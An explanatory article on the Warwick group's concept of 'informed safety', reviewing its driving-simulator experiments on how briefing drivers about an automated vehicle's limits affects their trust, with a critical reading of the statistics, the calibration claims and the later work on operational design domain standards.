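# Informed safety: Paul Jennings and colleagues on calibrating driver trust in automated vehicles

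## The Warwick group and its concepts of trust and knowledge

Informed safety is the idea that drivers should know what an automated vehicle can and cannot do, so that their trust matches its abilities. It belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Siddartha Khastgir, Stewart Birrell, Gunwant Dhadyalla and Paul Jennings developed it between 2016 and 2019 at WMG (formerly the Warwick Manufacturing Group), a department of the University of Warwick. In *Calibrating trust to increase the use of automated systems in a vehicle*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2016) discussed how a driver's trust changes and what might adjust it. In *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) named the idea and tested part of it in a driving simulator, where people trusted a vehicle more after hearing about its limits.

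Jennings is a physicist who joined WMG in 1992, according to James (2020), in *Five week focus on Education*, a profile for a recruitment firm. He led the Intelligent Vehicles team, which ran the simulator, and WMG's *Our People* now lists him as its director of research. The University of Warwick's *Accelerating the safe deployment of automated driving technologies* (2022) names him as the leader of that work. His own share in the trust papers is harder to establish. Khastgir is first and corresponding author of the 2018 paper, and Jennings is last, a position often given to a team's senior member. Warwick entered *Calibrating trust through knowledge* in the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research, without stating who contributed what. The same ideas appear throughout Khastgir's doctoral thesis, *Testing automated driving systems to calibrate drivers'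 trust*, and Jennings told James, speaking of doctoral projects in general, that he prefers to be a mentor because the candidate has to drive the project. This evidence is consistent with Khastgir doing most of the conceptual work while Jennings led the team, but does not prove it. Speaking to Verdict around 2019, Jennings stressed experience rather than briefings. He said that people in a self-driving car are on edge for a couple of junctions, and then "you learn to trust it through experience".

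### Overtrust, undertrust and the driver's task

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to correct it at any moment. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself without needing human intervention within its operational design domain (ODD), the specified road, weather and traffic conditions its makers built it for. The Warwick group called its simulated vehicles Level 4, but a person had to stop them in some hazards, so the human task in the experiments had much in common with supervising a Level 2 car.

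*Trust in Automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004) on which much later work builds, cites experiments in which operators with several tasks missed failures of highly reliable automation, while those who only had to monitor it caught almost all of them. Khastgir and colleagues point out another problem. The designer decides which parts of the driving the automation will handle, but the driver may assume a quite different division of labour.

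Two kinds of error follow, and the standard names for them come from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's work of 1997. Misuse means using automation for something it was not designed to do, as when a driver reads messages while a Level 2 car steers. Disuse means leaving it off where it would have worked. Lee and See give cases from outside the car. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground; in some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Overtrust, which is trust beyond what the system's performance warrants, can lead to misuse. Undertrust can lead to disuse. (Khastgir and colleagues mostly write "mistrust" for overtrust and "distrust" for undertrust.)

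Drivers' use of automation depends less closely on trust than these terms suggest. As evidence of disuse, Khastgir and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Volvo drivers used driver aids for 51% of their motorway driving time. But a driver may leave an aid off because switching it on is a nuisance. Lee and See warn that people sometimes don't engage automation they trust because they lack time or because the effort outweighs the benefit.

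### What calibration means

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, a person's confidence that an agent, human or machine, will help them get what they want when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Khastgir and colleagues add that this attitude is "history dependent", because what a driver already knows about a system affects their attitude towards it. This changes the emphasis more than the substance, since Lee and See had already called trust a history-dependent variable.

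The group adopts the definition of calibration by Bonnie Muir, an early researcher on trust in machines, as "the process of adjusting trust to correspond to an objective measure of trustworthiness". Lee and See illustrate the same idea with a graph of a person's trust against the system's capability. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and undertrust below. They also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. If a person trusts a very capable system and a poor one almost equally, resolution is low.

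Drivers can therefore come to trust a system more without their trust becoming better calibrated. Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust", and *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a joint statement by researchers from several universities and BMW, complains that some studies still aim to maximise trust. Khastgir's thesis has both aims, as one of its two stated challenges is how to increase trust, and it answers with a method for calibrating trust.

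### The framework of 2016

The framework chapter appeared online in July 2016, but the group cites it as a 2017 work. It starts from the premise that automation, long used heavily in aviation and manufacturing, poses new difficulties in cars because driver, vehicle and surroundings interact in more varied and faster-changing ways. The chapter adds eight factors to those already said to influence trust: knowledge, certification, situation awareness (the driver's grasp of what is happening around the car), workload, self-confidence, experience, consequence and willingness.

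Lee and See classify three of the eight differently. They treat workload, situation awareness and self-confidence as factors that, alongside trust, influence the decision to rely on a machine. In their account, a person with low trust in the automation and high confidence in their own skill tends to choose manual control, and one analysis they cite found that trust and self-confidence were independent. This matters to designers because telling drivers more about the system may not change much if they switch it off out of confidence in their own driving.

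The chapter also divides the calibration of trust into five stages. The first three are the initial, loss and distrust phases, and the last two make up the recovery phase. Different interventions might suit different stages, and the group went on to study one of them, a briefing before the drive.

Other research broadly supports this sequence. Lee and See report that trust falls after a temporary failure and then recovers, and that after a permanent fault it falls until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. The effect of a fault is largest at first and then fades exponentially. In two experiments on highly automated driving, Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, found that trust grew over the first interactions, dropped after a malfunction and recovered as the drive went on. Participants with a more transparent system showed no drop, so a driver need not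 pass through loss and distrust. Lee and See reached a similar view about a different proposed sequence, in which trust matures from predictability into faith. They concluded that trust depends on the information people have rather than on a fixed series of stages.

### Trust in the system and trust with the system

Khastgir and colleagues divide trust into two kinds, drawing on a 2008 study by Rajaonah and others that distinguished trust in automation from trust in cooperation with it.

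*Trust in the system* is the belief that the system can do what it is supposed to do. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a set distance from the car in front. A driver on the motorway who expects it to slow down when that car slows has trust in the system.

*Trust with the system* means being aware of the system's limits and able to adapt one's use to them. The same driver would show it by knowing that the lane-keeping camera detects road markings poorly in heavy rain, and taking over the steering when a downpour starts. The group explained the idea to its participants using the example of a mobile phone. People learn which rooms of their house have poor reception and make their calls from the others.

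Distinguishing trust in the system from trust with the system is useful because a driver can have one without the other. A driver may have little trust in a lane-keeping system and still handle it very well, while another may trust it completely without knowing where it stops working. However, trust with the system may not be a form of trust. Lee and See distinguish beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and they class trust as an attitude. Trust with the system combines a belief (I know the limits) with a skill (I can work around them). A person who rates it on a single scale might be reporting the belief, the skill or simply how comfortable the ride was.

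### Three sources of understanding

If trust depends on what drivers know, it matters where they learned it. Khastgir and colleagues distinguish three sources.

*Static knowledge* is what the driver has learned about the system before setting off. The group compares it to an owner's manual, but with more about what the designers intended and less about operating the controls. For example, a driver gains static knowledge when the dealer explains that the car recognises pedestrians by camera and that cameras work poorly in fog. Experience adds to this knowledge over time.

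*Real-time knowledge*, which the group also calls dynamic knowledge, comes from the vehicle during the drive. It covers the health of the automation, its current state and what it will do next. A display might show that the camera has lost the lane markings, or that the car is about to change lanes. In-car displays are known to distract drivers, but the group suggests that in an automated car they could bring an idle occupant's attention back to the road. The real-time knowledge a driver gains over many trips becomes static knowledge.

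The *internal mental model* is the set of beliefs that a person brings to the first use of a system without having made any effort to understand it. These beliefs come from news stories, friends and advertising. For example, a buyer who has seen a commercial in which nobody touches the wheel may assume that the driver doesn't need to hold it. Static knowledge is taught deliberately, partly to correct such beliefs, so it has to be accurate. Khastgir and colleagues cite Beggiato and Krems (2013) for the claim that drivers who start with wrong information need extra mental effort to revise it once they encounter the real system.

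Even accurate static knowledge can fade. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes a road study in which 15 people read the manual for adaptive cruise control and then drove with it ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off by the fifth. They tended to forget limitations they had read about but never met on the road. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on a briefing, because drivers most need the warning for rare failures.

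### Why a reason is worth more than a rule

The group takes its firm views on what a briefing should contain from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people control complex industrial plants. Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised and needs little thought, such as keeping a car in its lane. Rule-based behaviour applies a stored rule when a familiar sign appears, such as stopping at a red light. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no stored rule fits and the person has to work out what to do from an understanding of how the system works.

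The group uses fog as an example. Drivers who learn that the automated system relies on a camera, and that image recognition gets worse as visibility falls, can work out for themselves that fog, snow and a low sun can all cause problems. A rule that the system will not work in fog is easy to remember, but it doesn't help drivers in snow or low sun. The script that the group read to participants then described a fatal Tesla crash in which the system had not detected the white rear of a truck against a bright sky, a situation few people would think to include in a list of rules.

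Rasmussen also arranged knowledge of a system in levels, with its physical form at the bottom and its purpose at the top. Moving up explains what a part is for, and moving down explains how the job gets done. In a car that brakes for pedestrians, the braking system's purpose is to avoid hitting people, and its physical form includes a camera lens that can get dirty. Khastgir and colleagues argue that static knowledge lets drivers reason downwards from the purpose, and real-time knowledge lets them reason upwards from what is happening now. A driver who knows that braking depends on the camera and sees a warning that the camera is blocked can infer that the car may not brake for a pedestrian.

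Lee and See give reasons both to support and to doubt this. They recommend training operators in the mechanisms that govern the automation, and they note that rules can do harm when a situation departs from the normal. But they say that theories that treat trust as careful analysis probably overstate people's mental capacities, and that experts seldom make decisions by conscious calculation. A driver may have only a second or two to react when a pedestrian steps out, so reasoning about camera optics is more plausible beforehand, when deciding whether to use the system on a foggy morning.

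### Good failures

The group argues that telling people how a system fails need not put them off it, because some failures are "good failures", a notion it credits to Lee and See. Drivers can predict and prepare for these failures, so they do little damage to trust. Lee and See's review does not use the term, but it does contain supporting evidence. In studies of process control, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large fault that was always the same, and people went on relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance. Similarly, drivers can learn to slow down before sharp bends if their cruise control always fails to detect the car ahead there, but they would probably stop using it if it failed at random.

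A failure that is good in this sense is good for trust, but it can still kill someone if the driver reacts late. Somebody also has to discover the failure before anyone can warn drivers about it, so the other half of Khastgir's thesis sets out a way to derive test scenarios from a hazard analysis and find where a system breaks down. A briefing cannot tell drivers what the vehicle is about to do at the next roundabout, so the group expected static knowledge to affect trust in the system but to have only a limited effect on trust with the system.

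## The driving simulator experiments

Khastgir and colleagues tested this expectation by taking people on two simulated drives around the University of Warwick campus and explaining the vehicle's limits only before the second. Their paper appeared online in *Transportation Research Part C* in October 2018. The group had found no published research on how static knowledge of a vehicle's capability affects a driver's trust in it.

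Jennings and colleagues recruited 56 people by email, all with a full UK driving licence. Forty were men, and the average participant was 36 and had 14 years' driving experience. Simulator sickness and technical faults stopped eight people from finishing. Of the 48 who completed the study, 21 rode in a low-capability vehicle, 12 in a high-capability one, and 15 formed a control group that heard no briefing.

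### The two drives

The simulator was a Land Rover Evoque cab inside a cylindrical screen eight metres across, which surrounded the participant with images of the campus. Most participants knew the real roads. The vehicle drove itself at 10 to 30 miles an hour, and a complete drive lasted about ten minutes. The participant sat in the front passenger seat, away from the brake pedal, and held an emergency stop button. Pressing it once made the vehicle brake hard and stop, and pressing it again set the vehicle moving. Participants could press the button at any time, but a late press might not prevent a collision because the vehicle needed its full braking distance to stop.

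Each complete drive contained five hazards. Independent safety experts identified them through a hazard analysis based on ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, and chose them partly for what the simulator could reproduce:

- A pedestrian suddenly changes direction and steps in front of the vehicle.
- The vehicle accelerates towards a roundabout when it should brake.
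- Another vehicle suddenly comes into its path from a perpendicular lane.
- The vehicle joins a roundabout while another vehicle, which has right of way, is still on it.
- In fog or rain, the vehicle fails to detect traffic lights in time.

The low-capability vehicle could handle one of the five, so the participant had to stop it in the other four. The high-capability vehicle could handle four, so the participant had to stop it once.

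Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so the group used points to make a crash matter. Participants earned one point for every second in automated mode. They gained 200 points for stopping the vehicle when it couldn't have handled the situation, and lost 200 for stopping it when it could have. A crash cost 10,000 points and ended the drive. An uneventful ten-minute drive earned about 600 points, so one crash cancelled out more than 16 of them. The researchers asked participants to maximise their score, and to stop the vehicle only if they thought it couldn't cope or felt unsure about it. The scores were meant to keep people engaged, and the researchers did not analyse them.

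### The briefing and the ratings

Before the second drive, the researchers read participants in the two main groups a script with pictures, which three independent human factors experts had reviewed. In one passage, they told participants that the supplier had saved money by fitting a single low-quality camera with a narrow field of view. They then explained why cameras struggle in fog, adding that a camera, unlike a human driver, can't put on sunglasses or switch on the wipers, and showed a photograph taken from a car in fog.

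Another passage of the script, on the rules of the road, explained that a human driver knows someone waiting at a zebra crossing has right of way, but the camera system detects only a pedestrian whose intentions are unknown. The script compared this to giving a driving licence to someone who had never learned the rules. The low-capability group had more to learn than the high-capability group because its vehicle had more limitations.

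Participants in the control group rode in both vehicles. Eight began with the low-capability vehicle and seven with the high-capability one. The researchers told them that the two control systems came from different suppliers but didn't tell them what either system could do.

After each drive, participants drew a line across a 100 mm box to show their trust in the system (whether it can do its job) and another for their trust with the system (whether they can work around its limits). The group used its own scale because existing questionnaires don't separate the two.

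### Results

| Average per person | Low capability, before briefing | Low capability, after | High capability, before briefing | High capability, after | Statistical tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (0–100) | 32.4 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 70.5 | Briefing p = 0.000002; interaction p = 0.059 |
| Trust with the system (0–100) | 49.2 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 59.7 | Briefing p = 0.065; interaction p = 0.396 |
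| False presses | 0.47 | 2.67 | 1.73 (2.41 with outlier) | 1.36 (1.67 with outlier) | Low p = 0.000003; high p = 0.445 (outliers included) |
| Accidents | 1 | 0.38 | 0.58 (0.5 in the paper's test) | 0.42 | Low p = 0.000014; high p = 0.754 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. An interaction would mean that the ratings rose more in one group than in the other.

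Trust in the system rose in both groups, and it rose for 19 of the 21 people in the low-capability group. Khastgir and colleagues associate 52% of the variance in these ratings with the briefing. They also conclude that the vehicle's capability no longer affected people's trust once they had the briefing, but the figures support this less well. Trust rose by 33 points in the low-capability group and by 16 in the high-capability group, and with only 33 people and a p-value of 0.059, it is unclear whether that difference is real. This interaction test also compares only the sizes of the rises. The paper reports no direct test of whether the final ratings, 65.4 and 70.5, differed.

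Trust with the system rose too, but not significantly. The group had predicted a limited effect, and its explanation is that participants knew why the vehicle might fail but received no information from it during the drive. Some of their comments fit this. One wrote "warnings from the car missing", and another had managed to accommodate the system but found the "near misses and close calls" discomforting. Still, a rise of nearly 16 points in the low-capability group could be a real effect that the study was too small to confirm. (The paper's discussion gives 0.065 as the p-value of the interaction, but in the results that figure belongs to the briefing.)

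An accident ended the drive, so nobody could have more than one per drive, and the average number of accidents can be converted into a number of people. All 21 participants in the low-capability group had an accident on the first drive, and eight had one on the second. In the high-capability group, six or seven of the 12 had an accident on the first drive, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right, and five had one on the second. Failing to obey a traffic light counted as an accident. Most accidents happened because people pressed too late, rather than because they didn't press at all.

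False presses rose more than fivefold in the low-capability group and fell slightly in the high-capability group. The researchers removed one outlier from each drive when calculating the high-capability averages. The averages with and without these outliers imply that one person pressed needlessly ten times on the first drive and one did so five times on the second. With 12 people, a single nervous participant can change the average considerably.

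### How much the briefing explains

Most of the criticisms below are inferences from the design and the published figures. Khastgir and colleagues address the question of experience, and their reply is included with that criticism.

The briefing always came before the second drive, so anything else that changed between the drives, such as familiarity, could also have raised trust. In other simulator studies, people came to trust automation more just by using it. Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Take-Over Requests and Cultural Background on Automation Trust*, tested 80 German and Chinese drivers. Requests to take back control lowered their trust only temporarily, and both nationalities trusted the system more after the drive than before it. Another simulator study, *Trust in automation before and after the experience of take over*, found a similar rise among 72 people,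 although each had met three situations the automation couldn't handle.

The control group was meant to rule out this explanation. Its trust in the system did not change significantly between the two drives (p = 0.751), so Khastgir and colleagues argue that experience did not cause the rise in the other groups. But the control participants changed vehicles between drives, and knew it, so they had no chance to get used to either vehicle over a second drive. The researchers accept that the design prevents them from comparing the control group's ratings with those of the main groups, and they don't report the control group's averages. A better control group would have ridden in the same vehicle twice and heard a talk on a neutral subject in between.

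The control group may also have been too small to show much. Eight of its members went from the worse vehicle to the better one, and seven went the other way. If their trust had followed the vehicle's capability, it would have risen among the eight and fallen among the seven, but that pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.89). Yet in the main groups, trust in the same two vehicles differed by 22 points after the first drive. If the difference between a vehicle that fails in four hazards and one that fails in one didn't show up in 15 people's ratings, an effect of experience could easily have gone undetected too.

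Crashes distort the comparison in another way. Everyone in the low-capability group rated the vehicle after an accident on the first drive, but only eight of the 21 did so on the second. Kraus and colleagues found that trust drops after a malfunction and then recovers, so the first rating probably measured it near its lowest point, and part of the 33-point rise may be recovery. This objection is weaker for the high-capability group, where the number of accidents hardly changed between drives but trust still rose by 16 points. That smaller rise is probably better evidence of the briefing's effect than the larger one, though it comes from 12 people and the paper doesn't test it separately.

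The wording of the trust question may also have affected the ratings. Participants heard that trusting the system meant trusting that "it does what it says on the box". They knew nothing about this particular vehicle's abilities before the first drive, but before the second they heard that it had a poor camera and might not understand priorities at roundabouts. If it then pulled out in front of another car at a roundabout, it was behaving much as described, so a participant could reasonably give it a higher trust rating without expecting it to drive any better.

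Besides describing the system's limitations, the researcher read from the script that previous test results had been "extremely positive", which might raise anybody's trust, and advised participants to take caution, which might make anybody quicker to press the button. Fog and roundabout priorities appeared both in the script and among the five hazards, so participants could have done better on the second drive simply by watching for them, without reasoning from how the system worked, as the group wanted them to. Khastgir and colleagues take the higher trust ratings as a sign that people did reason in this way, but they report no test of whether participants understood the briefing or could apply it to a hazard it hadn't mentioned.

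### What a false press measures

The group treats a false press as a sign of distrust. On that reading, both trust and distrust of the vehicle rose in the low-capability group. Khastgir and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been told more than they could process, and that they lacked live information from the vehicle. The researchers conclude that combining a very limited system with extensive briefing is not a good solution.

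One simpler explanation is that people in the low-capability group had less time to press the button needlessly, because an accident ended every first drive in that group. The paper doesn't report how long those drives lasted, so readers can't calculate a rate per minute.

The points also made needless stops a sensible choice. Suppose a participant thinks there is a probability *q* that the vehicle will crash unless they stop it. Ignoring the few seconds lost, pressing scores 200*q* − 200(1 − *q*) points on average, and not pressing scores −10,000*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 200/10,400, or about 2%, so someone trying to maximise their score should press even when they are 97% sure that the vehicle will cope. The scoring was the same on both drives, so it can't explain the increase by itself. But a briefing that raised a participant's estimate of *q* from 1% to 5% would be enough to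 change their best choice, while leaving their trust very high.

It is also unclear whether the briefing helped people judge when to step in. People in the low-capability group prevented more accidents and made more unnecessary stops, which would also happen if they pressed more readily but were no better at telling a dangerous situation from a safe one. Separating these explanations would require the number of correct stops, which the paper doesn't report. The average of 2.67 false presses in this group suggests that many had little to do with the five hazards. The low-capability vehicle could handle only one of the hazards, so people must also have been stopping it in ordinary driving, or stopping it repeatedly in the same place. In the high-capability group, accidents and false presses both fell, as they would if people's judgement had improved, but neither change was significant.

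In their experiment, Hergeth and colleagues found no connection between what people said about their trust and the behavioural measures the researchers recorded, which is another reason not to infer trust directly from behaviour.

### What kind of vehicle it was

The group put participants in the passenger seat because it classed both vehicles as Level 4, but a vehicle that needs help with four out of five hazards is not really Level 4. SAE's *Automated driving*, a summary chart of the levels, defines a "request to intervene" as a notification from the system that a person should promptly start driving. The simulated vehicles gave no such warning, and participants noticed.

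The task was unusual even as a test of supervision. A driver in a Level 2 car can steer, slow down gently or switch the system off before a difficult junction, but these participants could only make an emergency stop. That may have made the briefing less useful than it would be on a real road, where a driver who knew about the camera might decide not to use the system in fog at all.

Khastgir and colleagues say that simulator results need to be checked separately in the real world. They also note that they tested only the static half of informed safety, and they planned further studies in which the vehicle would provide information during the drive.

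### The workload study

The group also ran a smaller simulator experiment to find out whether knowing more about the automation's capability makes the task harder. *Effect of Knowledge of Automation Capability on Trust and Workload* (2019) describes an exploratory study of 15 people, divided between a low-capability and a high-capability system. The group presented the paper at the AHFE human factors conference in Orlando in July 2018, and the proceedings are dated 2019, though the paper is sometimes dated 2017.

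Knowing the system's capability again raised participants' overall trust. It also raised their workload during the drive, though less with the high-capability system. This makes sense, since someone who has just heard about several ways a vehicle can fail has more to look out for. It also fits the main study, where the low-capability group made many more false presses after the briefing.

The abstract gives the direction of these effects but no scores. It doesn't specify the workload measure or whether the 15 people were also part of the larger sample. If they were, the rise in trust does not independently confirm the main result. With seven or eight people in each group, the difference in workload between the two systems could be due to chance.

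*Effect of Knowledge of Automation Capability on Trust and Workload* treats higher workload as a drawback and concludes that manufacturers should improve their systems as well as explain them, so that drivers' workload doesn't rise too much. But more workload may not be a drawback in a car that needs supervision, because a person with very little to do may stop paying attention.

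## Informed safety as an argument, and whether the results show calibrated trust

After the experiment, Khastgir and colleagues defined informed safety as informing the driver about "the safety limits of the automated system and its intention". The driver can learn this before the drive, during it or both. This is meant to bring trust to the appropriate level, which may mean raising it in people who doubt the system and lowering it in people who expect too much of it.

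Informed safety teaches drivers how the system works as well as the rules for using it. The Warwick group uses this difference to explain why trust rose in its experiment but not in two earlier studies, by Helldin and others in 2013 and Hergeth and others in 2017. Drivers in those studies learned about a system's boundaries but not the reasons for them. The explanation remains untested, because no participant in the Warwick experiment was given only the rules.

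An owner's manual is closer to what the group had in mind, but drivers can't use it to find out what the car is about to do, and the group considers it well known that people don't read manuals. The group suggests virtual tours at the dealership, short videos and voice assistants, and says someone would have to test whether they work.

Informed safety also differs from persuasion. An advertiser succeeds whenever trust goes up, but a briefing fails if it raises the trust of a driver who already trusts the car too much.

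### The premises

Khastgir and colleagues don't set out their case as a formal argument, but it depends on five claims:

1. Trust affects whether and how drivers use automation.
2. Trust that doesn't match the system leads to dangerous misuse or wasteful disuse.
3. Accurate knowledge of the system moves trust towards the right level.
4. Engineers can establish the system's limits by testing it.
5. This knowledge can reach drivers, who will remember it and act on it.

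Lee and See's review broadly supports the claims about use and mismatch, although people also leave automation off for reasons unrelated to trust. The simulator experiment tested whether knowledge moves trust towards the right level, but its results are harder to interpret than the group suggests.

### Similar trust in very different vehicles

After the briefing, people trusted a vehicle that could handle one in five hazards almost as much as others trusted a vehicle that could handle four in five. Muir's definition of calibration requires comparing trust with an objective measure of trustworthiness. Khastgir and colleagues never specify such a measure, but they label their vehicles 20% and 80% capable. The table uses those percentages as stand-ins for the ideal ratings.

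| | Capability | Trust before briefing | Trust after briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-capability vehicle | 20 | 32.4 (12.4 too high) | 65.4 (45.4 too high) |
| High-capability vehicle | 80 | 54.2 (25.8 too low) | 70.5 (9.5 too low) |
| Gap between vehicles | 60 | 21.8 | 5.1 |

On this measure, the briefing improved calibration for the better vehicle and made it much worse for the poorer one. The measure is crude, since five hazards are not a fair sample of driving and even the poorer vehicle drove normally for much of the route. But on any reasonable scale, two vehicles this different should get clearly different ratings, and the gap between their ratings shrank by about three quarters.

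In Lee and See's terms, this looks like a loss of resolution, since trust no longer varied much with capability. Before the briefing, trust rose by about 0.36 points for each percentage point of capability, and afterwards by about 0.09. Resolution is separate from the average level of trust, so someone who rated every system 50 might be right on average, but the ratings wouldn't help in deciding which system to rely on. There is no sign that resolution improved, but the loss is uncertain because the narrowing of the gap was not quite statistically significant and each person rated only one of the vehicles.

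Khastgir and colleagues see the similarity as a good result. Individual ratings were closer together after the briefing, which they suggest may reflect "appropriate calibration". But ratings can also converge on the wrong value.

The best reply on the group's behalf is that participants rated whether the system "does what it says on the box", and a weak system with an accurate label can do that. A torch sold with a two-hour battery that lasts two hours deserves as much trust, in this sense, as one sold with a ten-hour battery that lasts ten. If the briefing was accurate, both vehicles deserved high ratings, and the gap between their ratings should have shrunk.

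This reply defends the ratings but makes them weaker evidence, because the ratings before and after the briefing may then measure different things. A driver deciding whether to look away from the road also needs to know how much the car can do, which is a separate question from whether the dealer described it honestly.

A single overall rating also can't show whether trust varies appropriately between situations. Someone who has learned about cameras might trust the vehicle more in sunshine and less in fog, which would be an improvement in resolution even if the average rating went up. In *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018) asked 106 employees of a Dutch ministry how far they trusted a Level 2 car to cope with 12 situations, before and after they drove real Teslas, Mercedes and Volvos with an expert in the passenger seat. On a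 five-point scale, trust in the car's ability to keep its lane and distance in average traffic rose from 4.21 to 4.62, and trust that it would brake for a deer fell from 2.69 to 2.20. All the cars could keep their lane and distance in average traffic, but none could detect animals. The gap between the two ratings grew from 1.52 to 2.42.

That is much closer to the pattern calibration should produce. The question was also better, because participants rated whether they trusted the car enough not to take over. But the study had no control group, and the expert explained the car's functions during the drive, so it can't separate the effect of information from that of experience. Trust also fell for driving at night, which none of the participants had tried, so some of the change may have been general caution.

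### What people did with the button

The button presses at Warwick fit the idea of informed drivers better than the trust ratings do. On the first drive, people made fewer false presses in the low-capability vehicle than in the high-capability one, but on the second they made more. Accidents cut short every first drive in the low-capability vehicle, which may explain some of the reversal. Even so, after the briefing people were appropriately more cautious in the low-capability vehicle, although they reported trusting the two almost equally.

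The accident figures support the same conclusion. On the second drive, 13 of the 21 people in the low-capability vehicle avoided an accident, although they faced four hazards. Seven of the 12 people in the high-capability vehicle avoided one, and they faced only one hazard. If all the hazards were equally difficult and independent, people would have stopped in time at about 89% of hazards in the low-capability vehicle (because 0.89 to the fourth power is roughly 0.62, or 13 out of 21) and at 58% in the high-capability one. The comparison is rough because Khastgir and colleagues don't say which hazard the high-capability vehicle couldn't handle, and it may have been the hardest. People may also simply have pressed more readily.

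So the briefing may well have made people safer. The evidence for this is how they used the button, and it doesn't depend on their trust having increased.

### Calibrating trust or increasing it

Khastgir and colleagues note that their results imply a manufacturer could sell a low-capability system and still win drivers' trust by explaining it well. They reject this approach because of the rise in false presses. They believe some combination of capability and knowledge would maximise trust and minimise false presses, and they advise manufacturers to build highly capable systems and explain any remaining limits "to ensure high trust in the system".

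A simpler objection to the manufacturer's plan is that, if the aim is calibration, well-informed buyers should trust a weak system less. The group doesn't make this objection, and its ratings wouldn't support it.

The same tension appears in the title of the group's earlier chapter, *Calibrating trust to increase the use of automated systems in a vehicle*, where calibration is a means of getting people to use automation more. Two universities later submitted the 2018 paper by Khastgir and colleagues to the Research Excellence Framework and described its result differently. Warwick wrote that knowledge of a system's safety capability "can improve the calibration of trust". Coventry University, whose description is closer to what the experiment measured, wrote that such knowledge "leads to an increase in trust", even when it includes the system's limitations.

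When drivers trust a system too little, calibrating their trust means increasing it. The two aims conflict only for people who trust the system too much, and the experiment included no group chosen for overtrust. To test whether a briefing can lower excessive trust, researchers would need to recruit people whose expectations are too high, such as buyers who have seen only the advertising.

### Finding the limits

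A briefing can only be as accurate as the engineers' knowledge of the system. The other half of Khastgir's thesis, *Testing automated driving systems to calibrate drivers’ trust*, covers how engineers gain that knowledge. He starts from STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), in which engineers look for commands that would be dangerous in particular circumstances, such as accelerating towards a roundabout, and then work out what could cause the system to issue them. Khastgir extends the method to turn these findings into test scenarios. Because the briefing relies on the hazard analysis, he also devises rules for rating risks, so that the ratings depend less on an individual expert's judgement.

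In an article for Zenzic, the organisation that coordinates Britain's test facilities for self-driving vehicles, Khastgir calls "absolute safety" a myth. Studies have suggested that vehicles would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show that they are safer than human drivers, and he adds that even this would mean little on deserted roads. A vehicle can encounter an unlimited number of situations, so he wants developers to state accurately what it can and cannot handle, and drivers to keep it within those limits.

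The claim that engineers can establish a system's limits is therefore only partly true. They can tell drivers only about the failures they have found, so a driver whose trust matched those known limits exactly would still trust the system slightly too much if other failures remained undiscovered. The Warwick script made some allowance for this by including a warning that the vehicle was still being tested and that a programming bug could grow into a larger failure.

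Developers describe a system's known limits using the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD of a motorway system might be limited to dry conditions on a divided road with four lanes. Khastgir found that manufacturers defined their ODDs in very different ways, which made it harder to test vehicles and to inform drivers. In 2020 BSI, the British standards body, published PAS 1883, which sets out the minimum attributes an ODD should cover. Khastgir was the technical author of PAS 1883 and of the corresponding international standard, ISO 34503.

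Warwick claimed in its submission to the Research Excellence Framework, which assesses university research, that informed safety was influencing standards at BSI and ISO and that an SAE working group was using it. Khastgir's authorship shows a personal link between the trust research and the standards, but a shared vocabulary for engineers does not require anyone to explain an ODD to a driver.

A driver would need to know more than the ODD anyway. WMG's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2023), based on workshops with regulators and companies from road, air and sea transport, points out that an ODD describes operating conditions but not how the vehicle behaves in them. A driver could learn from an ODD that fog is outside the vehicle's limits, but not that the vehicle fails to give way at roundabouts. WMG accepts that no approval process could test every possible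 scenario, and recommends also auditing how developers design and monitor their systems.

WMG and the self-driving company Wayve have since applied the ODD to the data used to train and test these systems. *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (University of Warwick, 2025) describes their OASISS framework, which checks whether the data cover the conditions a vehicle is likely to meet, in realistic proportions, and lets developers justify any gaps. For example, the data for a vehicle intended for London should include snow, even if the vehicle isn't designed to drive in it.

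### From the driver to the public

In the 2023 report, WMG separates establishing how safe a system is from communicating it. It makes developers responsible for giving users the knowledge that informed safety requires. Workshop participants disagreed about how much to explain. Some argued that people start cautious and grow confident with familiarity, so developers should think carefully before telling them about risks in detail. Others replied that customers increasingly want to understand the basis of their decisions. WMG also observes that people distrust safety claims from anyone who stands to benefit, and recommends that independent organisations take a leading part in communicating safety.

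The Department for Transport, WMG and three other public bodies founded Partners for Automated Vehicle Education United Kingdom (PAVE UK) in February 2024. WMG's follow-up report that year describes it as the first national initiative for communicating the safety of self-driving vehicles. Khastgir, PAVE UK's director, told the journalist Anthony James (2024), in *How to build public trust in automated vehicles*, that the immediate task was to teach people the difference between driver assistance and self-driving. He cited a survey in which just over half of UK drivers thought they could already buy a fully autonomous car, and said their understanding was "not accurately calibrated". If PAVE UK corrects that belief, many people's trust in the cars now on sale should fall.

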